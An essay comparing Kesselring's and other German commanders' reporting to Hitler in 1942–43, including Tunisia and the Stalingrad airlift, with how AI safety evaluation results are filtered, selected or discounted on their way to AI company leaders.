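# Kesselring's optimistic reports to Hitler and the reporting of AI safety evaluations to company leaders

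## The two settings: a wartime headquarters and an AI company

On 1 March 1943 Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the German and Italian armies in Tunisia, sent a memorandum to his superior, Field Marshal Albert Kesselring. Rommel warned that the Allies could soon break his overstretched front at any point they chose, and he proposed a much shorter line. Two days later Kesselring passed Rommel's views to the German high command. He agreed that the front was too long, but added that the situation was not yet desperate and that giving up ground would make the loss of Tunisia more likely. Adolf Hitler rejected a withdrawal, and on 8 March the Italian high command, in line with his wishes, ordered the armies to stay forward and keep attacking.

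George Howe describes the episode in *The Enemy Strives to Retain the Initiative*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the campaign. He says Kesselring's view was natural for an air force officer, since the shorter line would have given airfields to the Allies. On this account, Kesselring need not have been frightened or dishonest. But his reports from Tunisia, and later from Italy, were more optimistic than Rommel's, and a common explanation is that he was afraid, because an officer in Nazi Germany who predicted failure risked a charge of defeatism. Other explanations are at least as simple. Kesselring may have believed what he wrote, and Hitler may have listened to him because he believed it.

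The same puzzle can arise wherever one person makes decisions based on other people's reports, as happens today in companies that build artificial intelligence. Their staff test new models for dangers and report the results to executives, who usually want to launch. If a company goes ahead with a bad launch despite a bad test result, it matters a good deal whether somebody hid the result, whether the company had put hopeful people in charge of the testing, or whether the person at the top read the result and launched anyway.

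### Who reported to whom in the Mediterranean

Hitler made the final decision. Theatre commanders reported to him through the OKW (Oberkommando der Wehrmacht), the high command of the German armed forces. General Alfred Jodl ran its operations staff, and Hitler's replies to a field commander could come back through Jodl.

Kesselring was one of those theatre commanders. He had begun as an artilleryman, moved into the new air force in the 1930s, and been Commander-in-Chief South since late 1941, with headquarters near Rome. The Axis had two armies in Tunisia. General Hans-Jürgen von Arnim had led the Fifth Panzer Army in the north since December 1942. The army that Rommel had brought back from Libya held the south and came under an Italian general, Giovanni Messe. In late February 1943 Rommel took command of the army group that joined the two, but he left on sick leave on 9 March and von Arnim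 succeeded him.

North Africa counted as an Italian theatre, and Comando Supremo, the Italian high command, formally commanded both armies. General Vittorio Ambrosio had headed it since the beginning of February. German officers had asked for an army group under Kesselring instead, but Hitler thought this politically inopportune, as Howe explains in *The New Situation*, an earlier chapter of the same history. The Germans still gained influence, because Kesselring moved nearly his whole operations staff into Comando Supremo, where it outnumbered Ambrosio's own. When Ambrosio protested, he was assured that the Germans would only make recommendations and requests.

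Commanders did not always follow the formal chain of command. On 24 February Kesselring and von Arnim met in Rome and agreed on an offensive along the entire northern front, which went far beyond the task Comando Supremo had just given von Arnim's army. Kesselring then had to explain the plan to an astonished Ambrosio. A staff officer told Rommel, who thought the plan completely unrealistic. A diagram of the chain of command would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to know whose opinion counted.

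Hitler had set out Kesselring's duties in a directive of 28 January. Kesselring was to represent Hitler's ideas to Mussolini and Comando Supremo, and he was the superior of the German commander over the two armies in Tunisia. He also directed German air and naval operations in the central Mediterranean and the whole system of supply for German troops there. So when he commented on Rommel's memorandum, he was responding to a warning that depended partly on supplies, for which he was responsible, and to a proposal to give up airfields that his own aircraft used.

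This shows that Hitler's headquarters did not cleanly separate the officer who ran an operation from the officer who assessed it. It does not show that Kesselring's comments were insincere. He could have believed them despite his stake in the answer, and he knew more about shipping and air cover than most. He was also not Hitler's only source of information. Rommel saw Hitler in person on 10 March, the day after leaving Tunisia.

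### What an AI company tests, and what it decides

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves harmfully, and is used to inform a decision about the model's use. To test for dangerous abilities, evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in real software, and count how many it completes. They then compare the score with that of earlier models or with a level at which the company has promised stronger protection. Tests of behaviour check whether the model, for example, deceives its user or helps with a request that it ought to refuse. Red-teaming is a looser exercise in which testers play the attacker and try to get round the model's protections in any way they can.

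The company's own employees do much of this work, with some help from outsiders. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive whose responsibilities include product management, said the company had put the model through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and adversarial testing by outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

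An AI company uses the results to decide whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. Companies publish safety frameworks that set out which results require which safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether a result meets a framework's criteria and what to do if it nearly does. That person may be the chief executive, who also has to think about revenue, customers and rivals.

An AI company can release a model for most purposes and restrict it for a few. Anthropic did this on 9 November 2026, when it released a single underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is for general use and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards flag a question in these fields, a less capable model often answers instead. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can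 apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic split the release because someone could misuse the model's abilities to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Nothing about this launch suggests that a warning failed to reach the company's leaders.

The example also shows that an evaluator's warning can double as a selling point, whereas nobody at Hitler's headquarters could have mistaken Rommel's count of Allied tanks for good news. Two months earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for the previous versions (a system card is the report on testing that a company publishes with a model) that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. The newer version, Mythos 5.2, scores higher still, reaching 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test concerning known software vulnerabilities, against 78.3%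 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic includes both figures among the benchmarks that advertise the model on its product page. The rise gives a security firm a reason to buy the model, but it gives an evaluator a reason to worry about who else might get access.

### Filtering, selection and discounting

Suppose a company wants to launch a new model on Monday. Skilled testers have made 200 attempts to get the model to help them break into a hospital's computer network, and its safeguards failed in 12 of them. The evaluation team concludes that this is too many and recommends a six-week delay for repairs. Suppose the team is right. The company might still launch on Monday, and this could happen in quite different ways.

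One route is filtering, which means leaving out, delaying or softening unwelcome findings before they reach the decision-maker. For example, the team writes a forty-page report, and its manager has to reduce it to one page. He writes that the safeguards held in 94% of attempts and that engineers are working on the remainder. His summary is accurate but leaves out the team's recommendation to wait, and the chief executive, who would have waited if she had seen it, approves the launch. The manager may have been afraid of her, or he may equally have thought that she was busy and that the engineers had the problem under control.

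Now suppose that nobody leaves anything out. A year earlier, the chief executive had to choose a new head of evaluations. The stricter candidate counted every failure of the safeguards. The more lenient candidate set aside any failure that had taken testers days of effort to produce, reasoning that few real attackers would go to such trouble. Both positions were honest and defensible. She promoted the lenient candidate, whose reports had always seemed more practical to her. He now sets aside nine of the 12 failures, reports three in 200, and recommends a launch. He believes his report, and the manager passes it on whole. The reported failure rate has still fallen from 6% to 1.5% because of whom she promoted. This is selection, the decision-maker's choice of which reporters to keep, promote or believe. It can bias reports even when every reporter is sincere.

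Discounting is receiving an accurate warning and giving it too little weight. In this version, the chief executive receives all forty pages, with the 12 failures and the recommendation intact, and she reads and understands them. But the team also asked for a delay before the previous launch, and nothing bad happened when she overruled it. With a rival about to release its own model, she approves the launch.

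An outsider sees the same thing in each case, a Monday launch that should have waited. Telling the cases apart requires the internal documents. If the manager filtered the findings, his one page will differ from the team's forty pages. If the problem was selection, the documents will agree at every level, and the evidence will be in the appointment records and in what the stricter candidate would have reported from the same 200 attempts. Discounting is the easiest to spot afterwards, because the file contains both the warning and the decision that went against it.

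If the evaluation team reported directly to the chief executive, its findings would bypass the manager's summary. This would do nothing about a lenient head of evaluations, and little about an executive who has already made up her mind.

Selection and discounting overlap when a decision-maker receives conflicting reports and believes the more hopeful one. It seems best to call this discounting when it happens to a particular warning, and selection when the same reporter is repeatedly believed and his career benefits. On that usage, the exchange of March 1943 looks at first more like discounting than filtering, because Rommel's views did reach the high command. Kesselring argued against them openly, and open disagreement is not filtering as long as the warning arrives intact.

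The other complication is hindsight. Saying that a decision-maker discounted a warning implies that it deserved more weight than it got. But pessimists are sometimes wrong, and a decision-maker who overrules a false alarm has made no mistake. Judging the decision therefore requires asking what the decision-maker could have known at the time, not only how things turned out.

### The limits of the comparison

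Hitler could have the officers who reported to him executed. A chief executive can dismiss an employee, and perhaps damage a career or cost someone a large sum in shares, but the employee can resign, find another job and hire a lawyer. Any argument from fear in Hitler's headquarters to fear in an AI company is therefore weak. Selection and discounting are a better basis for comparison because they can occur without fear, whenever a powerful person prefers some news, or some messengers, to others.

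Kesselring had to judge an enemy who was hiding and changing his plans, and he could not run the battle again to check his judgment, whereas an evaluation team can repeat a test or have outsiders repeat it. Troops who think they can hold a position may also hold it longer, so a commander's optimism can help make his prediction come true, but a model's ability to break into a network does not depend on the mood of the person who measures it. An AI company's mistakes can be harder to see, however. Everyone could see that Tunisia had fallen in May 1943, some ten weeks after Kesselring judged the position not yet desperate. A company that releases a dangerous model may see no harm for a long time, or none that anyone can trace to the model, and its executives may take this as proof that the warning was wrong.

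The reports also served different purposes. Hitler's regime was fighting a war of conquest and murdering civilians on an enormous scale, and Kesselring himself was convicted of war crimes. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Trial of Albert Kesselring* (1949), a British military court at Venice convicted him in 1947 over the killing of 335 Italians in the Ardeatine Caves and over orders that incited his troops to kill civilians. The court sentenced him to death, which the confirming officers commuted to life imprisonment. Comparing how reports reached leaders does not imply that an AI company's purposes resemble those of Nazi Germany. Better reporting might have helped Hitler to fight longer, so nobody need regret that he took the more hopeful view of Tunisia. But if an AI model could help someone build a weapon, the public has every reason to want the warning to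 reach the company's leaders.

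## How Hitler's headquarters treated bad news

Hitler and his officers used "defeatist" as an insult for colleagues who wanted to retreat, but in wartime Germany the word also described people who had committed a crime punishable by death. Whether fear explains Kesselring's optimism depends partly on whether a field marshal had reason to fear prosecution or only the insult.

The crime was *Wehrkraftzersetzung*, undermining the war effort. A decree that came into force in August 1939 defined it to include inciting soldiers to disobey, helping people to evade service, and publicly trying to weaken the German people's will to fight. The penalty was death, or prison in less serious cases. The law applied to civilians as well as soldiers, and judges came to treat almost any remark as public if the listener might repeat it. Elfriede Scholz, a Dresden dressmaker and the sister of the novelist Erich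 Maria Remarque, told a customer that the war was lost. The People's Court sentenced her to death, and she was guillotined in December 1943.

A commander's secret report to his superiors was treated differently, since describing his situation was part of his job. Rommel told Hitler in person that a whole theatre was lost, and he was never tried for it. Failing in battle could be more dangerous than reporting bad news. In November 1942 General Ferdinand Heim's weak armoured corps could not stop the Soviet breakthrough near Stalingrad, and Hitler dismissed him. Nicolaus von Below, Hitler's air force adjutant, writes in his memoir *At Hitler's Side* that Heim was then sentenced to death, but that Hitler's chief adjutant, Rudolf Schmundt, obtained a reprieve.

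### What a general stood to lose

A general who brought Hitler bad news usually risked losing his post, and retreating put it at greater risk than a gloomy report did. After the German advance on Moscow failed in December 1941, Hitler replaced the army's commander-in-chief, all three army group commanders on the Eastern Front and several army commanders. Richard Evans (2020), writing for the Australian War Memorial, explains that one of them, the tank general Heinz Guderian, had carried out tactical withdrawals when Hitler wanted the troops to stand firm. Field Marshal Fedor von Bock went on sick leave that winter and returned in the new year to command another army group, but Hitler dismissed him in the summer for being too cautious.

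Colonel General Erich Hoepner lost his command in January 1942 for moving a corps without permission. Hitler's order accused him of endangering Hitler's authority and expelled him from the armed forces "with all the consequences that that implies". But according to von Below, Hoepner was not court-martialled and kept his pension and army quarters, because Schmundt interpreted the order generously. The military lawyers had been unwilling to be as harsh as Hitler demanded. In April Hitler responded by having the Reichstag acclaim his right to punish any German, including officers, without the usual procedures, which left generals with no legal protection against him.

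Before the defeat at Moscow, the generals did not pass on supply warnings to Hitler because they were as eager to continue the advance as he was, according to Williamson Murray's 2014 article for HistoryNet. The army's supply experts had told them in late September, and again in November, that the troops would be almost completely unprepared for winter if the advance continued. On this account, the generals filtered the bad news out of enthusiasm, not fear of dismissal. Murray also thinks that Hitler would have pushed on even if he had been warned.

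Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, held his post until 24 September 1942. In Evans' account, Hitler shouted that Halder always proposed withdrawal and accused him of losing his nerve. Von Below, who was glad to see Halder go, remembered another complaint, that Halder could see a problem developing on the map but had no ideas for solving it.

Halder lost his post during a larger quarrel. Jodl had flown to the Caucasus to see Field Marshal Wilhelm List, whose advance had stalled, and reported the difficulties on his return. Hitler said he had not sent Jodl to collect misgivings. Jodl shouted back that Hitler's orders were impossible. Hitler dismissed List but kept Jodl. He also stopped shaking hands with his officers, began eating alone, and brought in stenographers to record every word at his conferences.

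Hitler told von Below that most of the older generals were past their best and that younger officers must replace them. He chose Kurt Zeitzler to succeed Halder, and Zeitzler began the job energetically. Hitler may have hoped for more agreeable reports, and he got them for about two months. By late November, no one at headquarters opposed Hitler's plans more stubbornly than Zeitzler. A leader who picks people for their energy and confidence can still get pessimistic reports from them when the facts are bad.

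### Rommel asks to leave Africa

Rommel wanted to give up far more ground than Halder ever had. After his defeat at El Alamein in early November 1942, he concluded that the Axis had lost North Africa and should take its troops back to Europe. His main argument was supply. That month 4,879 tons of petrol reached the Axis forces there and 8,110 tons were lost on the way, according to *Bardia to Enfidaville*, a volume of New Zealand's official war history. By 20 November he was arguing that they should retreat across all of western Libya and make their main stand at the Gabes Gap in Tunisia.

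On 28 November Rommel flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and proposed giving up the African theatre. According to Rommel's papers, which his family published after the war, Hitler flew into a rage, accused Rommel's men of throwing away their weapons, and said that a bridgehead in Africa was a political necessity. Rommel was first ordered to put every man into the line at El Agheila, in Libya, and hold it to the last. After four days of talks he had permission to fall back to Buerat, further west, but he was to hold that position to the last. By 2 December he had decided to begin leaving El Agheila on the 5th.

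Marshal Ettore Bastico, the Italian governor of Libya and nominally Rommel's superior, was among those who called him a defeatist. Rommel strongly rejected the charge, saying that he was a realist and that some people "simply did not have the courage to look facts in the face". The Allies eventually captured some 250,000 Axis troops, roughly what he had predicted. His critics could reply that holding Tunisia for six months kept the Allies out of Italy for just as long.

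Rommel kept his army after the meeting, and by late February he commanded an army group, from which he sent his memorandum of March 1943. But von Below says that Rommel had by then lost much of his glamour. An officer watching this could conclude that pessimism would probably not get him killed but would lose him Hitler's confidence, which fits what Hitler said about optimism in August 1944.

Hitler could also be angry when bad news came late. On the night of 2–3 November, Rommel reported that he was already retreating from El Alamein, but the duty officer at headquarters, a reserve major, did not pass the message on until morning. Hitler blamed the staff for negligence and temporarily demoted the major. Jodl's deputy, Walter Warlimont, fell out of favour. The staff may have forgotten this by June 1944, when, as Murray recounts, they refused to wake Hitler with the news of the Normandy landings.

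### Who chose what Hitler saw

Geoffrey Megargee, a historian of the German high command, writes in a BBC article that Hitler held a situation conference every afternoon and another late at night. Staff officers briefed him on what each unit was doing, down to divisions and sometimes lower, and he gave orders aloud. Hitler had an extraordinary memory for detail and grew annoyed if a figure did not match what he had heard before.

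The briefing officers' power came from choosing what to put on the map. The army general staff reported on Russia, and the OKW on the other theatres. The OKW also received detailed daily reports from the Eastern Front until late September 1942, when it was almost completely cut out, according to the *Note On Sources* in the US Army's history of that front. After that, Jodl and Keitel at the OKW could no longer easily check what Zeitzler, the army chief of staff, told Hitler about Russia.

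But Hitler had other ways of checking. He telephoned field commanders or summoned them to headquarters. Senior commanders also felt free to contact him directly, and they knew, as Megargee puts it, that the last man to brief him often got what he wanted. They could also go through Hitler's aides, who, according to Warlimont's *Inside Hitler's Headquarters*, offered the service chiefs an easy way round the OKW. The Nazi Party and the SS each had a network of informers who reported on the field generals' staffs. All this made it risky to conceal a defeat, but it also rewarded a commander who could get to Hitler last with a hopeful plan.

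The details about the informers come from five of the stenographers, whom an American interviewed in December 1945 and quotes in a memoir, *Witness to Barbarism*. The stenographers worked in pairs, one at each end of the table, and Hitler wanted a full transcript within 48 hours so that no general could later claim to have misunderstood an order. They remembered that he would listen to bad news but soon change the subject, and that he skipped the disagreeable parts of reports. Even if subordinates gave him a complete report, he would filter it himself. The memoir should be read with some care, because it presents the interviews as long dialogues and contains mistakes. For example, one speaker dates the German army's surrender at Stalingrad to December 1942, more than a month too early.

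The clearest case of filtering at headquarters comes from before the war, and Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the OKW, admitted to it himself. In March 1938, the night before German troops moved into Austria, the army's leaders telephoned him repeatedly, begging him to talk Hitler out of it. Keitel promised to ask, did not, and rang back to say that Hitler had refused. In a later account, which Warlimont quotes, he explained that the request would have ruined Hitler's opinion of the army chiefs, and that he had "wanted to save both sides that experience". He had little apparent reason to invent a story that reflects so badly on him. If his explanation is honest, he suppressed the warning to avoid conflict between Hitler and the army's leaders.

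Hitler had picked Keitel for the job a few weeks earlier. Werner von Blomberg, the outgoing war minister, described the choice to Warlimont in 1945. By his account, Hitler asked who the general in Blomberg's office was, and Blomberg answered that Keitel only ran the office and was out of the question. Hitler replied that this was exactly the man he was looking for. The story reached print through two men with grudges, but Keitel's record supports it. Jodl was a different kind of admirer, and his early loyalty looks sincere. In August 1938 he complained in his diary, where nobody was forcing him to praise Hitler, that the general staff did not believe in Hitler's genius.

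### The Stalingrad airlift

On 23 November 1942 Soviet forces surrounded some 250,000 men of the Sixth Army, under General Friedrich Paulus, at Stalingrad. Hitler refused to let them break out and decided to supply them by air. In *Stalingrad*, Hayward (1997) found from the air force commanders' diaries that Hitler had more or less made up his mind before he spoke to Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. This differs from the familiar account, in which Göring promised an impossible airlift to win back Hitler's favour and Hitler trusted him.

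Göring's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, made the first promise. On 20 November Hitler told him that the Sixth Army would probably be cut off for a short time, and Jeschonnek immediately said that the air force could supply it if it had enough aircraft and airfields. He pointed out that the air force had kept 100,000 men alive at Demyansk the previous winter. Those men had needed 300 tons of supplies a day, and the air force had committed almost 500 transports to have about 150 fit to fly on a given day.

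The comparison with Demyansk was an argument against the airlift. At the same rate, the 250,000 men at Stalingrad would need 750 tons a day. Each aircraft at Demyansk carried about two tons, so Stalingrad would need about 375 loads a day and, with the same share of aircraft out of action, a fleet of 1,250. The German air force had far fewer to spare. The Soviet air force, which had hardly interfered at Demyansk, was also much stronger at Stalingrad.

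Göring first backed the plan by telephone, probably on 21 November, before he had looked at any figures. The next day he told Hitler in person that it could be done, then left for Paris, where he spent four days visiting art dealers. His standing had suffered because he had failed to defeat Britain from the air or protect German cities from bombing. His friend Bruno Lörzer recalled in 1956 that Göring had explained his decision by saying that Hitler had said the Sixth Army was lost without the air force, so Göring would have been blamed if he had refused. A confident yes allowed him to win favour and avoid blame, at least for a few weeks.

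Göring does not seem to have promised a particular tonnage at first. By Zeitzler's account, when Göring later heard that the army needed 500 tons every flying day, he said he could deliver it. Deliveries eventually averaged 117 tons a day, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Luftwaffe's Stalingrad Airlift*.

| | Tons a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Army's first request | 750 | Hayward |
| Its reduced request, a few days later | 500 | Hayward |
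| Zeitzler's minimum, as an average | 300 | Hayward |
| Zeitzler's minimum, allowing for days without flying | 500 | Hayward |
| High command's order | 300 | Hayward |
| Flown in on 25 November | 75 | Hayward |
| Average over the 71 days of the airlift | 117 | Osprey Publishing |

Göring does seem to have kept one piece of bad news from Hitler. Jeschonnek's supply officer found that the standard "250 kg" and "1,000 kg" supply containers held only about two-thirds of those weights, because they were named after the bombs they replaced. Jeschonnek told Göring and asked him to give Hitler the correct figures. Göring forbade any correction, telephoned Hitler and repeated his promise. Hayward treats this as deliberate concealment, and it rules out the idea that Göring sincerely believed in the airlift. The evidence is rather thin, however, because it comes from the diary of Göring's deputy, Erhard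 Milch, who heard the story only in 1946 and took it as further proof that Göring was a fraud.

The correction might not have changed anything, because Hitler had already rejected stronger objections. The commanders who would have to fly in the supplies all said it was impossible, including the most senior, Wolfram von Richthofen, whom Hitler liked and admired. The commander of the army group around Stalingrad telegraphed on 22 November that the available aircraft could carry a tenth of what the troops needed. Jeschonnek took back his assurance. Zeitzler passed on the commanders' views, and Hitler told him to stop listening to "defeatist" officers.

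Richthofen asked several times to speak to Hitler, but nobody would put his call through. Hitler received his warning second-hand, from a chief of staff whom Hitler thought too anxious. Richthofen nevertheless wrote in his diary on 25 November that Hitler "heard everything we had to say" and had decided against them. He wrote this within a day or so of the decision and had no reason to excuse Hitler's staff. Hitler seems to have heard the warning and discounted it, though he might have given it more weight if it had come from someone he trusted.

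Hitler also had support from respected officers. On 24 November Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whom he had just put in charge of the relief attempt, reported that a breakout was the safest course but that the army could still be saved where it was if reinforcements and supplies arrived in time. Hitler told his advisers that this was much closer to his own view. Jodl gave similar advice. Hayward suggests that Jodl was still smarting from the quarrel in September and wanted to avoid another. That is plausible, but Manstein reached much the same conclusion without such a quarrel, so Jodl may simply have agreed.

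In January Paulus sent out a young captain, Winrich Behr, who told Hitler plainly that there was no hope. The report came too late for Hitler to do anything useful with it, but he said afterwards that he had very seldom received one so clear and sober. Von Below, who recalled this remark, was about to become Behr's brother-in-law, but his account fits the general pattern that Hitler could listen to a frank report without punishing the man who brought it.

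### The generals as witnesses

Many of these stories come from German generals writing after the war. Megargee says the picture of Hitler as a madman who refused to listen to experts owes much to former subordinates with reputations to protect. Hitler did, in Megargee's view, tend to reject whatever did not fit his preconceptions, but the generals resisted him less often than they later claimed, and sometimes with less reason.

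The generals' own wartime papers contradict their later accounts in places. After the war Guderian blamed Hitler alone for halting the tanks before Dunkirk in 1940, but Murray points out that Guderian's war diary shows he had himself asked for a halt to rest and refit. Manstein wrote in his memoirs that Göring was responsible for the airlift, but he had also sent Hitler a hopeful report on the day of the decision. *The War Inside Their Heads*, a thesis on the genre, examines Kesselring's memoirs alongside Guderian's, Manstein's and Warlimont's as unreliable accounts that helped shape West German views of the war.

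Even an honest memoir can mislead. Zeitzler described calling Göring's promise a lie in front of Hitler, and many writers place this scene just before Hitler's final order of 24 November. Hayward thinks the quarrel did happen, but Göring was in Paris until the 27th, so it most likely took place three days after the decision, too late to influence it. Von Below wrote that Göring gave his assurance in East Prussia after Hitler returned there on the 23rd, which is hard to accept for the same reason. Von Below had lost his diaries at the end of the war and worked from notes he made as a prisoner.

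Wartime telegrams from the front and Richthofen's diary provide considerable evidence that Hitler rejected accurate reports about Stalingrad. There is much less wartime evidence that reports were filtered before they reached him, since Keitel's admission and the story of the containers both date from after the war. This may be partly because officers had more reason to keep copies of warnings that had been ignored than of warnings they had suppressed. The stenographers' transcripts could have helped, but the SS burned most of them in 1945.

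The stenographers recalled witnessing one rejected warning. In September 1944 Hitler, ill in bed, told Jodl that he wanted to attack through the Ardennes and take Antwerp. Jodl kept saying that there were not enough troops, supplies or fuel. The stenographer taking notes recalls in *Witness to Barbarism* that Hitler answered that he would get all he needed when he reached Antwerp. The offensive failed about halfway to Antwerp.

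The best-known stories of Hitler's rages concern the army's estimates of Soviet strength, and they come from two chiefs of staff he dismissed. In a 1949 pamphlet, Halder described how Hitler reacted in 1942 when an officer read him a report that Stalin could still raise more than a million men north of Stalingrad. Halder wrote that Hitler went for the officer with clenched fists and foam at the corners of his mouth.

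The army's intelligence estimates were sometimes wrong. In 1941 the army had expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions, but by August it had counted 360, as Halder noted in his diary. In the autumn of 1942 the army's intelligence branch for the east, under Reinhard Gehlen, expected the next Soviet offensive against the centre of the front. Hitler was more worried about the Don, north-west of Stalingrad. A major offensive began there on 19 November, although a second one struck the centre six days later. Hitler therefore had some reason to distrust Gehlen's branch, besides disliking its reports.

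On Christmas Eve 1944 Guderian, the chief of the general staff, went to Hitler's headquarters in the west to ask him to call off the Ardennes offensive and send the spare forces east, according to *The January Offensive*, a chapter of the US Army's history. He returned on 9 January 1945 with Gehlen's maps and charts, which put the Soviet advantage in infantry at eleven to one. Guderian recalled in his memoirs that Hitler called the estimates completely idiotic and said the man who had made them belonged in a lunatic asylum. Guderian answered that in that case Hitler had better have him certified as well.

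This account flatters Guderian and may not be accurate in every detail. But the Soviets did attack three days later, and by the end of the month they were on the Oder, within reach of Berlin. Whatever Hitler shouted on 9 January, neither Guderian nor Gehlen lost his job for the warning that day. Guderian stayed in his post until late March and Gehlen until April.

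## Supply promises and warnings in Tunisia, 1943

The dispute over Tunisia is better documented than most of the scenes at Hitler's headquarters. George Howe's US Army history of the campaign draws mainly on war diaries, minutes and reports that German and Italian staffs wrote at the time. The dispute was also about quantities of supplies. The Axis troops depended on ships and aircraft from Italy for ammunition and fuel, so Kesselring's promises can be compared with what arrived.

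### Kesselring's assurance in January

Within a week of taking command of the Fifth Panzer Army in December 1942, von Arnim told Kesselring that far too few supplies were arriving. He estimated the need at 24,000 tons a month, half for his own army and half for Rommel's. By 12 January, when Kesselring discussed supplies with Hitler, the estimate for the two armies had risen to 60,000 tons. Kesselring assured Hitler that they could have that much. According to *The New Situation*, he expected more ships from the ports of southern France, which the Axis had occupied in November, and thought that Tunis and Bizerte could unload the extra cargo.

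Kesselring also had misgivings about the naval protection of the convoys, and he presumably told Hitler about them that day, since Howe found them in a German account of the discussion. He also asked for two more motorised divisions, which an officer who merely wanted to please Hitler would probably not have done. He argued that moving troops from one army in Tunisia to the other did not count as reinforcement. The battle for Stalingrad was consuming Germany's reserves, and Hitler only allowed him to send the Hermann Göring Division at once.

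Howe calls the assurance on supplies optimistic, and his figures for earlier deliveries support this. From November to January the Axis got 100,594 tons to North Africa by sea and air. *Axis Troop and Supply Shipments*, an appendix to his history, shows from German army records that 26,941 tons of this went to Libya, so Tunisia received an average of less than 25,000 tons a month. On these figures, Kesselring was promising to more than double deliveries just after a month in which the Allies had sunk 26 of 127 ships.

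Kesselring's promise of 60,000 tons looks modest against the Italian navy's statistics, which Hammond (2020) uses in *The End in North Africa and the Shipping Crisis*. They show 60,619 tons of cargo landed in Tunisia in December, 70,193 in January and 60,038 in February. The German army's figures differ largely because they left out the weight of tanks, guns and vehicles and seem to have covered mainly what German troops received. The British official historians, Playfair, Molony and colleagues (1966), note in *The Mediterranean and Middle East* that only about half of the cargo in March and April was for purely German needs. Since Kesselring's 60,000 tons had to supply Italian troops as well, the Italian figures are the fairer test, and they show he was right for two months.

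Several estimates of what was needed were higher than 60,000 tons. In early January Rommel's staff estimated that the two armies would need 150,000 tons a month to defend Tunisia successfully, according to a paper in *Il Mediterraneo quale elemento del Potere Marittimo*, the proceedings of a 1996 conference on naval history. In February Warlimont, Jodl's deputy at the OKW, put the minimum at 70,000 tons, and he, von Arnim and Ambrosio agreed that 80,000 to 90,000 would be much more comfortable. In March the army group's own supply chief, Colonel Heigl, put the minimum at 69,000 tons, including what civilians needed.

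These officers were partly answering different questions. The troops could eat and replace what they used up with 60,000 or 70,000 tons a month, but they needed about twice as much to build up stocks for a major battle. Kesselring could have been roughly right about the tonnage and still have given Hitler a false idea of the army's prospects. Hammond reports that he did so, claiming that 60,000 tons would be enough to defend the region. But Hitler was more hopeful than Kesselring and was promising 150,000 tons a month, so it is hard to argue that Kesselring's figure made Hitler optimistic.

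### Von Arnim and Rommel warn of defeat

On 18 January the German ship *Ankara* sank, probably on a British mine, with 700 tons of ammunition for von Arnim's army, which had begun an attack that day. Von Arnim had already reported to Kesselring that the situation was bad. On 22 January he wrote him a personal letter. According to Playfair and colleagues' summary, he said that announcements from Rome of ammunition "loaded and on the way" meant little to the troops if nothing arrived. Even when such an announcement was accurate, a commander could not tell from it how many shells he would have.

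The OKW also had its own sources. After visiting Tunisia in early February, Warlimont called the position a "house of cards" and said that supply should dominate every decision there. On 23 February Keitel wrote that without guaranteed supplies every other effort in Tunisia would be useless. Headquarters therefore knew of the danger, but Keitel's note does not prove that Hitler heard this warning, since Keitel had kept one from him in 1938.

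Rommel took over the army group in late February and asked his two army commanders for their views. Von Arnim replied on 26 February that the Axis had some 350,000 men in Tunisia, of whom 120,000 were fighting troops. They were spread so thinly that each two and a half miles of front had on average one company and two guns. He wanted a shorter front and at least 140,000 tons of supplies a month. He wrote that if he were General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, he would attack the ships, ports and airfields rather than bother with a great offensive. Without supplies, he predicted, the Axis would lose Tunisia by July. It lost Tunisia seven weeks earlier than that. Messe, the Italian commander in the south, also doubted that his troops could hold.

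Von Arnim, one of the pessimists, was less frank about his own operations, and the clearest omission in these weeks is in his army's reporting. On the day he wrote his estimate, he began the northern offensive that he and Kesselring had agreed on in Rome, sending his tanks onto mountain roads where they could not manoeuvre. By 1 March, 22 of his 77 tanks were total losses and another 49 were disabled, leaving six fit to fight. His army's summary of 3 March included the 22 but not the 49, and Howe remarks in *The Enemy Strives to Retain the Initiative* that it did not give the whole picture. Von Arnim may simply have followed the usual practice of counting total losses, and his workshops did repair many of the disabled tanks.

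Rommel sent his memorandum on 1 March, with von Arnim's and Messe's estimates attached. He wrote that the Axis front was 387 miles long and that 341 miles of it were very weakly held. He counted 130,000 Allied troops in the west and 80,000 in the south, where General Bernard Montgomery's British Eighth Army was approaching. Together they had more than 1,200 tanks. The Axis could delay an offensive by attacking first, but could not contain one once it began.

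Rommel proposed to abandon southern and central Tunisia and bring the two Axis armies together on a 93-mile front, covering Tunis and Bizerte and ending at Enfidaville on the east coast. He admitted that this would let the two Allied armies join up and would give them airfields, but the Axis would have a line it could hold for a long time. He repeated the figure of 140,000 tons a month and asked what the high command's long-range plans for Tunisia were.

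### Kesselring's comments and Hitler's answer

When Kesselring forwarded Rommel's views to the OKW on 3 March, he conceded that the front needed to be shorter but argued that the airfields were essential to a strong defence. He thought the Axis should give them up only when the situation became desperate, and he did not believe it was.

He recommended a series of attacks by tanks and other mobile troops in the north and centre to prolong the lull. Messe's army was also about to attack Montgomery from the Mareth Line, a belt of old French fortifications in the south. If that attack succeeded, the Axis would gain several weeks to bring in supplies and strengthen the positions further back. If it failed, the Axis should prepare the Mareth Line and the Gabes Gap behind it for defence in depth.

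The argument about airfields was serious. Hammond describes Rommel's choice as a "deadly Catch-22", because a shorter front would reduce how far supplies had to travel by land but would expose the troops to heavier air attack. The case for Kesselring's programme of attacks was much weaker. The northern offensive had just left most of its own tanks out of action, and the attack on Montgomery at Médenine on 6 March failed within a day. Playfair and colleagues estimate that 44 to 56 tanks were lost there.

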